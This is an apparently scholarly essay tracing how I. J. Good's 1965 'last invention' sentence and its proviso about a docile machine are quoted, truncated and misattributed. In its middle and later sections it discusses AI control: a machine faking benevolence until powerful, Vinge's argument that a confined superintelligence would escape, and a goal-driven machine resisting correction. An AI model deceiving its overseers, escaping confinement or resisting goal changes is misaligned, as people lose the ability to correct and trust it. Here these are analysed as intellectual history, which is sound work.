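# The misattribution of I. J. Good's "last invention" sentence

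## What Good wrote in 1965

The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote the "last invention" sentence in a long 1965 paper on how people might build a machine far cleverer than any human being. He said that once people had built one, they would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Writers have repeated the line ever since, and many have made mistakes. Some drop the condition, some name no source, and some credit the words, or the idea behind them, to somebody more famous.

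Good (1916–2009) earned a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge and in May 1941 joined the codebreakers at Bletchley Park, where he worked with Alan Turing on German naval ciphers. After the war he worked with Turing again, on early computers at Manchester University, and then spent about a decade at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. He became known as a Bayesian statistician, treating probability as a degree of belief that evidence raises or lowers. When the paper appeared, he held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and at the Atlas Computer Laboratory, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*.

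### The passage

The "last invention" sentence appears near the beginning of Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), at the start of a section on what such a machine would be worth. Good first defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argues, an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines". He concludes that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind, and cites three of his own earlier pieces. The "first ultraintelligent machine", he writes, is therefore "the *last* invention that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good finds it curious that people make this point "so seldom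 outside of science fiction", and adds that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously.

Copies of the paper differ on whether "last" is in italics. Jeff Kaufman, who read the whole paper in November 2026, prints the word in italics in his LessWrong post, *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026), and links to the copy in Stanford University's Feigenbaum collection. A web version that Robert J. Bradbury edited in 1999 has the word in ordinary type, but that version has lost all its italics and still contains Bradbury's notes to himself, such as a reminder to check a superscript beside a probability that reads "108". Retyping easily loses italics and hardly ever adds them, so Kaufman's version is probably right.

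### The argument, step by step

Spelled out, Good's reasoning runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on, and the result is an intelligence explosion.
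5. So people need invent nothing after the first ultraintelligent machine.

Good leaves the reader to fill in the repetition in step 4, and he also moves quickly through step 3. By his definition, the machine is a better designer than any man. To conclude that it can improve on *itself*, one has to add that men designed the first one, so a better designer should be able to beat what they made. This is reasonable but not quite a deduction, because the definition compares the machine with any single man, and no single man would have built it. Good himself expected that nobody would start designing it in earnest before "many people have talked big, and others have built small". A machine could outdo each of those people separately and still fall short of what they managed together. Running many copies of the machine would close the gap, but Good expected the cost of even one to be "exceedingly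 high".

Good makes a bigger jump from "the machine *could* design better machines" to "there *would* then be an explosion." A machine that could design better machines might not do so. Somebody, or the machine itself, has to want the better machine and find the parts and the money for it.

In the next paragraph, Good recalls a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He does not consider this "an insuperable difficulty", even if machines can be egotistical, because the machine could keep its job and "gradually improve itself out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. Williams (2026), in *Musing On AI From 1964*, a short piece for the electronics site Hackaday, mentions the machine that fears replacement but omits Good's answer.

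The answer deals with only one motive for refusing, and does so weakly, because a machine that minds being replaced might also mind changing beyond recognition. It doesn't cover a machine with no ambition, or owners who decline to buy the new equipment.

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because a series of machines, each better than the last, need not amount to an explosion. If the first machine scores 1 on some scale of ability, and its successors add a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, every machine beats its predecessor but none ever reaches 2. An explosion requires gains that do not dwindle from one generation to the next, and generations that do not take ever longer to build. Good's premises do not establish either condition.

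Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has done much to keep Good's argument in circulation, opens a long study of it by quoting the paragraph and then treats the explosion as an open problem. He asks about the growth rate of what he calls cognitive reinvestment, the use of intelligence to produce more intelligence. In one part of the study he considers the minimal conditions that would spark an explosion, which he would have no reason to do if the explosion followed from the definition alone.

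Good was certain only that an intelligence explosion would follow if someone built an ultraintelligent machine. He said only that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

He was also careful about a premise that his readers tend to skip, the cost of getting from human-level intelligence to something far above it. In August 1962 B. V. Bowden had argued on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good took this as proof that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion. He granted that a machine of ordinary attainments would be uneconomical, but if people could build one, he thought it "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. He gave no calculation for the factor of two.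 If the ultraintelligent machine cost a thousand times as much, Bowden's joke would still have had some force.

### The IBM lecture of 1958

Good had already presented much of this argument in a lecture at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, on 17 December 1958. IBM printed the text in June 1959 as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of the lecture is about the perceptron, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's early design for a machine that learns to recognise shapes, and Good discusses the intelligence explosion only at the very end.

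Good told his audience that once there is a "good enough" machine, at a cost of perhaps $100,000,000, "it can be put to work designing an even better machine". At that point, he said, "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He predicted that machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and that people would no longer need to work. He said the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings".

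Good's 1958 lecture makes the same basic argument as the 1965 paper, but the wording differs in ways that matter for quotation. In the lecture, Good describes a machine that is "good enough" and gives a price, whereas in the paper he uses a defined term. He predicts an explosion but does not yet call it an *intelligence* explosion. He says it will "clearly" happen, with as little support as he later gives for "unquestionably". The gap between "could" and "would" is narrower in the lecture, though, because people have already decided to put the machine to work. Good's safeguard in 1958 was an aim that people give the machines, and in 1965 it was the machine's docility. The phrase "last invention" does not appear in the 1958 passage. The closest remark is that people will not have to work, which is a broader claim about labour and much less quotable.

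The lecture also suggests that Good expected the explosion to be sudden. He thought it probable that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near a "critical size", and that there would then be only a very short time between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. The term "critical size" is also used of nuclear chain reactions, although Good does not make the comparison. Because he expected a short transition, he favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which would lengthen it and give people a chance to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years, if anyone managed to build one in the next hundred years at all.

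The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than Good's 1965 sentence. History of Information credits the 1965 paper with originating the concept later called the technological singularity, which is about six years too late. The timeline in Muehlhauser (2012) lists the intelligence explosion under 1959 and treats the 1965 phrase as a later name for it. Good's own references go back further, to a 1951 book review in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*. The other two pieces he cites are the IBM lecture and an essay called *The social implications of artificial intelligence*, from an anthology he had co-edited. He placed these references directly before the famous sentence, where Kaufman's quotation has an ellipsis. A reader who knows the passage only in that form would not learn that Good regarded the explosion as something he had already written about.

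### Why the paper has three dates

People date the paper to 1964, 1965 or 1966. Much of the confusion comes from a footnote on its first page, where Good says he based the paper on two talks, one at a conference at the University of California, Los Angeles, in October 1962 and one at the winter meetings of the IEEE, the electrical engineers' professional body, in January 1963. He completed a first draft in April 1963 and a "slightly amended version" in May 1964. The amended version is presumably the source of the 1964 date, which Kaufman and Williams both use, as does flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post that reproduces the footnote.

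The paper was published in *Advances in Computers*, a series of survey volumes. The computer science bibliography dblp lists it on pages 31–88 of *Advances in Computers, Volume 6* (1965). Virginia Tech, where Good taught from 1967, catalogues its reprint, Good (1965), with a 1965 copyright line. Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography instead lists the paper as Good (1966). The Longterm Wiki heads its entry Good (1965) but then gives the year as 1966, which seems to come from the publisher's online record.

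Good's reference list also makes 1964 an unlikely year for the printed paper. He cites the fifth volume of the same series as a 1964 publication and dates three of his own works 1965, two of them still in press. The finished manuscript can fairly be dated to 1964, but 1965 is the date to cite.

### Around the famous paragraph

Kaufman read the paper because he had only seen people cite it for a single paragraph. He had been at a protest for AI regulation the day before, and he thinks that building an ultraintelligent machine at the present pace would be completely irresponsible. So the paper's first sentence struck him: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

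The opening sentence is close to the opposite of what one would expect from Good, whom people mostly quote as warning of danger. Kaufman thinks Good feared that humanity would kill itself off without such a machine, and he points to Good's later remark that it would give the human race "a good chance of surviving indefinitely". This reading is plausible. Good never explains the opening sentence directly, but he writes that the machines might solve the problems "created by microbes and men", as well as the social problems they would cause themselves.

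Good makes the remark about survival in a half-joking attempt to put a price on the machine. The economist C. F. Carter had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. Good reasons that an ultraintelligent machine must be worth far more and suggests a "megakeynes", a million times as much, or 10¹⁷ pounds. He adds that "the sign is uncertain", as the human race might become redundant. He also wonders whether a machine could feel pain and whether it would be right to dismantle an obsolete one. In 1965, then, Good held both that people needed the machine to survive and that its value might be negative, and he made little effort to reconcile the two views. According to his assistant, Leslie Pendleton, he later wrote in an unpublished autobiographical statement of 1998 that he suspected an ultraintelligent machine would lead to the extinction of man.

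The section containing this takes up about four of the paper's 58 pages. Most of the rest is a theory of how the brain stores memories and meanings, which Good adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb. Hebb had proposed that a thought corresponds to a large group of neurons firing together, called a cell assembly. Good added smaller "subassemblies", which stay active after the larger group stops firing and help determine the next thought. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to work similarly, using a vast artificial neural network that would learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does.

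## The proviso about a docile machine, and how the wording was changed

Good's claim about the last invention holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The machine has to supply the method of control, so it has to help before anyone knows how to make it help. The condition "provided that we can control it", which Good did not write, would have allowed for people to work out a method beforehand.

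The proviso looks circular. If the machine already does as people ask, they seem to have control of it and to need no instructions. The word "keep" mostly resolves this, because a machine could be docile when first switched on and become less so later, especially if it goes on improving itself. While it was still docile, people could ask it how to control it later.

Good also relied on the machines to help with the social problems they would cause. In his 1962 essay, he expected them to give political and economic advice on overpopulation and unemployment. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat quotes the essay in a chapter of his book *Our Final Invention* that the website io9 ran as an excerpt (Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*).

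People would still have to take the machine's instructions on trust. A machine that far surpasses them at every intellectual activity could presumably design a control scheme with a flaw that nobody would find. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, warns in its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* that a machine with other aims might do best by "faking benevolence" until it is powerful. People might catch a bad scheme, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one, as with a mathematical proof. But the machine might be trying to fool them, and the proviso gives them no test for real docility.

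The blogger at flyingpenguin dislikes the word "docile" and compares it to the language of men who feared educated women and of Americans who denied Black people schooling. Good wanted the machine to be as intelligent as possible and was counting on that intelligence for instructions on how to control it, so the comparison works better as a complaint about demanding obedience than about denying education. Good did wonder whether a machine could feel pain, and if it can, asking it to design its own restraints is uncomfortable.

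### If the machine is not docile

Good does not say what happens if the machine is not docile. One possibility is that people would still need to invent a way to control it, so the machine would not be the last invention they need make. This is the more literal reading, since the proviso qualifies a claim about what people *need*.

The machine could also be humanity's last invention because it takes over or kills everyone. Good had been considering such outcomes since his 1958 lecture.

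People may badly need a means of control and still have no chance to invent it. MIRI expects roughly this. Its FAQ argues that constraints added to a superintelligence "pit human design skills against superintelligence", and that the machine would remove them, get round them or build another machine without them. If the machine had a smaller advantage, or depended on expensive hardware that people could switch off, people might have time to find their own method of control.

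Barrat reads more into the proviso than Good put there. He writes that Good did not believe people would know how to control the machine, so the machine would have to tell them. Good wrote that the machine would be the *last* invention people needed to make, provided that it told them how to control it. If people worked out the method themselves, that method would be the last invention and the machine the one before it.

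### Copies with and without the proviso

Many sources end the quotation at "need ever make", including MIRI's FAQ, History of Information, and organism.earth's quotation page, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. The philosopher David Chalmers also ends it there in *The Singularity* (2010), which he wrote partly to bring the subject to other philosophers' attention. More recent examples are Information Age's *Could AI outsmart us and wipe out humanity*, from 2025, and a commentary by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey in the Taipei Times of March 2026.

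Other writers keep the proviso. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote it in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, a student ethics competition case that Santa Clara University put online in May 2015. The campaign group PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful AI, includes it on its *Quotes* page.

| Copy | Proviso | Omission marked? | Control of machines discussed nearby? |
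|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | missing | no | at length, without Good's proviso |
| MIRI | missing | no | at length, without Good's proviso |
| History of Information | missing | no | no |
| organism.earth | missing | no | no |
| Information Age | missing | no | yes, without Good's proviso |
| Taipei Times | missing | no | only a mention of human supervisors |
| Connolly and colleagues | present | nothing cut from the sentence | yes, but no comment on the proviso itself |
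| PauseAI | present | no, though the opening is missing | in other people's quotations |

None of the truncated copies has an ellipsis, so a reader has no way of telling that the sentence went on.

Chalmers has a reasonable defence. He quotes Good for the argument that machines will design better machines, and the proviso plays no part in that argument. He also hardly hides the problem of control, since he later spends many pages on how people might constrain such machines. He considers an AI that answers questions but has no goals of its own, which is close to Good's docile machine. He thinks it might be a useful first step but would probably not be stable in the long run, because somebody would eventually build systems with more autonomy. But if he wanted only the argument, he could have ended the quotation one sentence earlier, at "left far behind". Since he went on to quote the "last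 invention" claim, he should have included the proviso.

The same goes for MIRI. Its omission is odder because much of its FAQ is about keeping a superintelligence safe, and the proviso it cut from the opening quotation is an early statement of that problem.

Some of these copies may come from Chalmers. In flyingpenguin's transcription of the passage, the comma after "intelligence explosion" is inside the quotation marks, in the American style. Chalmers puts it outside, and so do MIRI, which recommends his paper as further reading, and an unfinished book on ethics and superintelligence posted online as *BOOK DRAFT*, which cites him a few lines later. Both also end the quotation exactly where he does. This is weak evidence, because anyone used to British punctuation would move the comma, and PauseAI puts it outside in a copy that keeps the proviso. History of Information and organism.earth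 put the comma inside, so they probably got their short versions from somewhere else.

In Good's full sentence, the promise is that people can stop inventing, and the warning is in the proviso. Without the proviso, readers can take the line in opposite ways. Frey treats it only as a promise, calling Good's idea "the secular gospel of Silicon Valley" and a seductive story. The Information Age writer treats the promise itself as a warning, introducing the same words with "somewhat ominously".

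Frey's article is also a good test of whether the omission damages an argument. He attacks what he calls the last-invention thesis, which he says would require people to become unnecessary "even as partners or supervisors". Good left people at least one job, keeping the machine under control, so Frey is attacking a stronger claim than Good's full sentence makes. Restoring the proviso would not answer most of his objections, though, because even a perfectly docile machine would face the obstacles he describes. He argues that the weakest step after a discovery limits how useful it is, so a new medicine still has to get through clinical trials, manufacturing and regulators. He adds that much practical knowledge exists only in people's routines, which is why foreign delegations travelled to see Henry Ford's factories.

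Frey also points out that in 2023 researchers showed how an amateur could reliably beat the best Go programs by steering them into unfamiliar positions. By Good's definition, a machine with gaps like that is not ultraintelligent, because it does not surpass people at everything. That answers the objection, but somebody still has to build a machine without the gaps.

A quotation that keeps the proviso can also be incomplete. PauseAI includes Good's warning but begins at "An ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", which omits his reason for expecting an explosion: the definition and the premise that designing machines is an intellectual activity.

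### Barrat's ellipsis

Barrat first quotes the passage only as far as "need ever make", followed by an ellipsis, so that he can restore the rest later. Shortly afterwards he complains that writers almost always leave out two important things, the opening sentence of Good's paper and the second half of the "last invention" sentence. He then prints the latter in full, with the proviso in italics. Anyone who checked only the first quotation would count him among the people who drop the proviso.

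Barrat's readers may not copy both halves. A course page at Roanoke College takes the short version from his book and gives his remark about control as a separate quotation. The page keeps the ellipsis, so students can at least see that something is missing.

### Good's own short version

Good himself left out the proviso when he returned to the idea in the conclusions of the 1965 paper, which is the best evidence against treating every omission as a distortion. In that passage, which organism.earth also reproduces, he calls it "more probable than not" that the machine will be built in the twentieth century and that it "will be the last invention that man need make", because it will lead to an intelligence explosion that will transform society "in an unimaginable way". The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge later joined the two passages with an ellipsis in *Technological Singularity*.

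So Good was willing to state the idea without its condition, at least in a summary at the end of a long paper. He may have expected readers to remember the proviso, and he may also have thought docility fairly likely. His "more probable than not" applies to the combined claim that someone builds the machine in time and that it is the last invention people need. If the second part still depends on docility, he must have put the chance of a docile machine above one half as well. That would make him more optimistic than people who quote the proviso as a dire warning tend to suggest.

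The truncated copies are still inaccurate quotations. Good wrote "need *ever* make" in the sentence with the proviso and "need make" in the conclusions. All six truncated copies in the table have "ever", so they come from the earlier sentence and stop before the proviso. A writer who wants a short version can quote the conclusions accurately, but should include Good's forecast for the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, which may make the line less attractive to quote.

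### From "need" to "will"

On 25 November 2012 the University of Cambridge published *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, a news article about plans for a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). According to the article, Good wrote that the machine would be the "last invention" that mankind "will ever make". In the article, only the words "last invention" are in quotation marks, so this is strictly a restatement of Good's line rather than a misquotation, but it still changes what he claimed.

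Good wrote "need", meaning that human invention would become unnecessary. People might still invent for pleasure, just as they still play chess although computers play it better. If he had written "will", he would have been predicting that human invention would stop. The difference matters most if the machine is not docile. If it wiped people out before they found a way to control it, it would be the last invention they ever made, though not the last they needed to make. Changing "need" to "will" therefore turns Good's promise into a statement that also fits the disaster his proviso was meant to exclude.

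The Cambridge article probably draws on the paper's conclusions, which follow the same order: someone will build the machine, it will be the last invention, and there will be an intelligence explosion. If so, Good himself left out the proviso, and the only real change is the verb. The article also gives the wrong place of publication, *New Scientist* instead of *Advances in Computers*.

CSER repeated both errors when it put the article on its own site as *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, leaving *New Scientist* and "will ever make" unchanged. Afflictor's *This Machine Would Be The ‘Last Invention’ That Mankind Will Ever Make*, a blog post that reproduces part of the article, puts the whole restatement in quotation marks as its headline. This is fair as a quotation from the Cambridge article, but someone who sees only the headline and Good's name below it could easily take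 the words for his.

Two of the centre's founders, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, avoided the choice of verb. In *Artificial intelligence*, an article for The Conversation, they wrote that Good had called the creation of such a machine "our last invention", and added that pessimists think this unlikely to be good news. The phrase leaves open whether people stop inventing because they no longer need to or because they no longer can. Rough Type's *The last invention* argues that modern readers assume the worst. Good wrote when people had more faith in computers, and the phrase now suggests "not our deliverance but our demise".

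### The 1998 note

Good later came to a similar view. His unpublished 1998 statement was a biography that the IEEE Computer Society requested when it gave him its Computer Pioneer Award. He wrote it in the third person, and nobody read it out at the ceremony. Barrat learned of it when he visited Virginia Tech after Good's death, and Good's assistant Pendleton gave him a copy.

In it Good quotes the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, about the survival of man, and says he now suspects that "survival" should be "extinction". The changed sentence reads slightly oddly, because it makes the extinction of man *depend* on building the machine early, as if people were hoping for it. He suggests the change because he thinks international competition makes it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compares people to lemmings. He also repeats a line from the 1965 paper, that man would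 probably "construct the deus ex machina in his own image". In 1965 the line was a guess about how the first machine would work, but it sounds much less friendly after the comparison to lemmings.

Competition is a separate worry from the one in the proviso. A country in a race may not wait to find out whether its machine is docile, and a docile machine offers little protection if a rival builds one that isn't. Chalmers later made the related point that financial or military competition may lead people to ignore constraints on AI.

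In the lines that Barrat quotes, Good corrects only the opening sentence, not the "last invention" sentence. Changing "need" to "will" in the 1965 sentence does not convey his later, darker view, which writers can quote from the 1998 note instead.

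## What Turing, Vinge, Kurzweil, Bostrom and Hawking said themselves

Several people more famous than Good have said things that sound like his "last invention" sentence, and some were quoting him. A passage is a credited quotation if it repeats Good's words and names him, and a restatement if it puts the same idea in a new sentence, whether or not it mentions him.

The "last invention" idea is that once people have built a machine far cleverer than themselves, they don't need to invent anything more. The claim that clever machines will overtake, rule or kill people is similar but not the same, because it could be true even if people still needed to invent plenty of things.

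A restatement that does not credit Good makes misattribution easier, because a reader who first meets the idea there has no reason to trace it to him. The restatement is not itself a misattribution, since its author wrote his own sentence.

### Turing: machines taking control

Turing came closest to Good's sentence in two talks from 1951. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, which the BBC first broadcast on 15 May, he asked where people would be if a machine thought "more intelligently than we do". He thought people would feel humbled as a species even if they kept control of the machines, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede us, which worries nobody because we have lived beside them for so long without their getting much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was closer, but still allowed up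 to a thousand years for it.

Turing went further in *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*. Once machine thinking had started, he said, it would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could "converse with each other to sharpen their wits", so people should expect them "to take control" at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*. Turing liked to tease, and scholars disagree about how seriously he meant this.

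Like Good's machines, Turing's surpass people and keep improving, but they improve by talking to one another. Turing does not say in these passages that they would design better machines, or that people could stop inventing. He thought that intellectuals who feared for their jobs were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do in "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say". His remedy was a power switch, which people can work themselves, whereas Good was counting on the machine to explain how to control it.

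Turing died in 1954, eleven years before Good published the sentence, so he can't have quoted or restated it. The two men had worked together at Bletchley Park and at Manchester, and they may well have talked about machines that surpass their makers. That would give Turing a part in the history of the idea, but it wouldn't justify attributing Good's sentence to him.

### Vinge: a full quotation and an objection

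Vinge credits Good in *Technological Singularity*, which he first presented at a NASA symposium in March 1993. His quotation starts with Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine and keeps the proviso. He also traces the word "singularity" to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, but notes that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary technical progress in mind.

Vinge then writes that Good "has captured the essence of the runaway" but "does not pursue its most ...". Such a machine would not be humankind's tool, Vinge writes, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees". His criticism of Good is about right, if slightly harsh. Good had raised the possibility of extermination in 1958 and of human redundancy in 1965, but he gave these outcomes only a few lines.

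Vinge's objection is to the proviso, and he argues for it later in the essay. Eric Drexler, who wrote about the future of nanotechnology, had suggested that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about half a minute of the masters' time, and Vinge thinks the prisoner would surely work out an escape within some years. The analogy assumes that enough thinking would reveal a way out, which might not be true of a very simple prison. Still, the prisoner could escape through any single weakness the jailers had missed.

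Vinge also considers building rules into the machine's mind. He thinks any rules strict enough to work would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition would favour the more dangerous machines without rules. By 1998 Good shared this worry about competition.

Vinge's own closest sentence is about the intelligence explosion. When greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, he sees no reason why progress would not include "the creation of still more intelligent entities", and faster each time. He leaves the "last invention" claim to Good, and it would not fit all of his scenarios. He thought that joining people closely to computers might be an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building a separate machine, and in that case the new inventors would be partly human. The most he hopes for is that people become "their own successors", and that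 those who prefer to stay as they are get kind treatment, perhaps with "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". That appearance would not meet Good's condition, which requires the machine to be docile and not just seem so.

### Kurzweil: Good as an epigraph

In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2005) also quotes Good by name. The section that introduces his subject opens with three quotations: a joke by the computer scientist Mark Miller, a passage from Vinge's essay, and Good's paragraph, with the title of the paper and the year 1965. The credit is correct, but the quotation ends with a full stop after "need ever make", and nothing marks the missing proviso.

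Kurzweil could probably have found the whole sentence easily. He thanks a Robert Bradbury among his researchers, presumably the man who had edited the web version of Good's paper in 1999. The passage from Vinge on the same page ends with a runaway "beyond any hope of control", so someone who read only the epigraphs would think that Vinge worried about control and Good did not.

On the next page Kurzweil credits Good again, this time paraphrasing him as describing an intelligence explosion in which machines design their next generation "without human intervention". Good's paragraph doesn't contain that condition. In the 1958 lecture, people put the machine to work on designing a better one, and in 1965 Good wanted people to keep the machine under control.

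Kurzweil's own statements about machines that improve themselves restate the idea of an intelligence explosion. He writes, for example, that machines able to engineer technology as people do will have access to their own source code and can change it, in a cycle that gets faster and faster. At the end of the chapter he stages an imaginary conversation in which Charles Darwin says it has just "occurred to" him that a machine more intelligent than people should be able to design its own next generation. This is an odd remark to find nine pages after the epigraph from Good, but readers are unlikely to take it for a real quotation.

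According to *The Prophet* in The New Republic, Kurzweil writes in his later book *The Singularity Is Nearer* that cutting people out of AI development "will unlock stunning rates of progress". This too is about the speed of runaway progress and leaves open whether people need to invent anything afterwards.

The only "last invention" sentence in the section of Kurzweil's 2005 book that introduces the Singularity is Good's, and it fits awkwardly with Kurzweil's own beliefs. He expects people to merge with their machines, partly through tiny robots in the blood vessels of the brain. "Future machines will be human, even if they are not biological", he writes. If he is right, whatever the machines invent will still be a human invention, so humans will have no last invention.

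He also expects the machines to look like "devoted servants" to people who remain biological, using only a trivial part of the machines' intelligence. So he more or less assumes the docility that Good made a condition, but a later chapter does have a section on protection from "unfriendly" AI.

### Bostrom: the same idea in his own words

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the hardest of the five to sort out because he has repeatedly made Good's point in his own words. The earliest example is in a conference paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003). He made the point again in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay for the website Edge that shares its title with his later book, and in a 2015 TED talk, whose description Singularity Weblog reproduces. The Financial Times printed another version in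 an interview, *Artificial intelligence* (Thornhill, 2016), and one more appears in the entrepreneur Vikas Shah's *Nick Bostrom — It's the ultimate invention*.

| Source | Bostrom's words | Reason given with them |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 paper | "may be the last invention humans ever need to make" | it would do research much better than any human |
| 2009 essay | "the last invention biological man would ever need to make" | by definition, it would be much better at inventing |
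| 2015 talk | "the last invention that humanity will ever need to make" | machines will overtake human intelligence |
| 2016 interview | "the last invention humans will ever need to make" | AI automates brain power, as industry automated muscle |
| Shah | "the last one we'll ever need to make" | AI will invent far better than people can |

Good's name does not appear in these sentences or anywhere else in the 2003 paper, the 2009 essay or the Financial Times interview. But "last invention", "ever", "need" and "make" are all Good's words, and Bostrom very probably got them from Good, directly or through someone else. Bostrom's 2003 paper cites Vinge's essay, which quotes Good's passage in full.

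Bostrom quotes Good by name in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), so he was not hiding the source. Two years later he left Good out of a conversation with a journalist, which is normal because people don't usually cite sources when they talk. The omission is harder to excuse in the 2003 paper, which has a reference list of ten works.

Bostrom's argument is shorter than Good's because it leaves out the intelligence explosion. He argues that people won't need to invent once a machine is better at it. In 2003 he lists self-improvement as a separate point, so his conclusion could hold even if the machine never improved itself.

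Good compares the machine with any single man, which is a weak step in his reasoning. Bostrom comes close to fixing it when he says that a superintelligence would be better at research than any human and "possibly better even than all humans taken together". The "possibly" matters because people would still need the scientific community if the machine beat every scientist but not the whole community.

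Even a machine that invents better than people may still need human inventors, just as an excellent engineer may be better than her assistants at every part of the job and still need them because she has only so many hours. Bostrom can answer that artificial minds can be copied at a cost close to zero once the hardware exists. Good could not have relied on this answer, because he expected even one machine to be exceedingly expensive.

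The word "biological" in the 2009 version also improves on Good's sentence. Bostrom thought one route to superintelligence might be to scan a human brain in detail and run a copy on a computer. The copy would arguably be a person and could go on inventing, so he limits the claim to people with ordinary brains. This limit would also exclude Kurzweil's merged humans.

Bostrom's sentences lack the proviso that Good included in his, and Bostrom's reason does not work without something like it. A machine could be the best inventor in the world and never invent anything for people, who would then still have to invent their own medicines and power stations, if the machine let them. A machine that invents better than we do removes our need to invent only if it shares its inventions, or at least does as people ask.

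Bostrom puts his version of Good's condition outside the "last invention" sentence. In the 2003 paper it takes up a section on the machine's motives, and in the last paragraph of the 2009 essay he says that humanity's future might depend on making the system "human-friendly". In the Financial Times interview, he discusses what he calls the control problem well after the "last invention" line. So he cares about the condition at least as much as Good did, but anyone who copies only the sentence omits it.

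Bostrom's condition also differs from Good's. In 2003 he wanted designers to make friendliness the machine's top goal before they switched it on. He argued that the machine would then stay friendly, because a machine that wants to help people can see that changing this goal would make it less helpful. If he is right, nobody needs the machine's advice on how to keep it under control. But the same argument applies to any goal the machine starts with, including a badly chosen one. His example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which resists every attempt to change that goal.

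By the time of his TED talk, Bostrom was closer to Good. In the excerpts that CSER published, he proposed an AI that "uses its intelligence to learn what we value", so that people would not have to write out everything they care about. The machine helps make itself safe, as in Good's proviso, but people must first give it the goal of acting on what it learns. Bostrom said he was fairly optimistic that this could be done, but he worried that somebody would build a superintelligent machine before anyone had solved the additional problem of making it safe.

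The Financial Times printed the "last invention" line a second time as a display quotation, in large type with Bostrom's name under it, and changed "not just another cool gadget" to "not just a cool gadget". A second display quotation made a larger change to a line from Bostrom's book, which says that people facing "the prospect of an intelligence explosion" are like small children playing with a bomb. The newspaper shortened the phrase to "the prospect of AI", which removed Good's own term.

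### Hawking: the last event

Stephen Hawking's closest wording to Good's sentence is about an event rather than an invention. It comes from *Stephen Hawking* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014), a newspaper article he wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The Independent published it while *Transcendence* was in cinemas, a film in which Johnny Depp's character uses the title word for runaway machine self-improvement. The headline names only Hawking, although the line below it mentions "a group of leading scientists".

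The four wrote that success in creating AI would be "the biggest event in human history", but might also be "the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

This is a different claim from Good's. Good's sentence is about work that people can stop doing, and human history can continue after people no longer need to invent anything. The sentence in The Independent is about whether people survive, because if the creation of AI is the last event in human history, there will be no people afterwards, or at least none whose actions would count as history.

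The two sentences also have opposite conditions. Good's machine is the last invention people need *provided* that they can keep it under control. For Hawking and his co-authors, AI may be the last event *unless* people learn to avoid the risks. Good's claim therefore applies only if things go well, while theirs is about what may happen if things go badly. The sentences sound alike mainly because both contain the word "last".

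They do credit Good, but for the idea of an intelligence explosion. "As Irving Good realised in 1965", they write, machines with superhuman intelligence could "repeatedly improve their design even further", which would set off what Vinge called a singularity. The date is wrong, since Good had already described the explosion in his 1958 lecture. They come nearest to the "last invention" a few lines later, where they imagine AI "out-inventing human researchers", outsmarting financial markets and developing weapons that people cannot understand. Bostrom bases his version on AI inventing better than people do, but they do not conclude from this that people could stop inventing.

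Later in 2014 Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He was answering a question about his new speech system, which learned how he thought and suggested his next words. The sentence is his own and is not about inventions.

Live Science's *Stephen Hawking*, a news report on the BBC interview, also describes the joint article, published in The Huffington Post in April, and names all four authors. The reporter writes that they forecast that AI "will be" the biggest event in human history and that it may also be the last. The original had "would be" and continued "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". The reporter left out this condition too, within a year of the article's writing.

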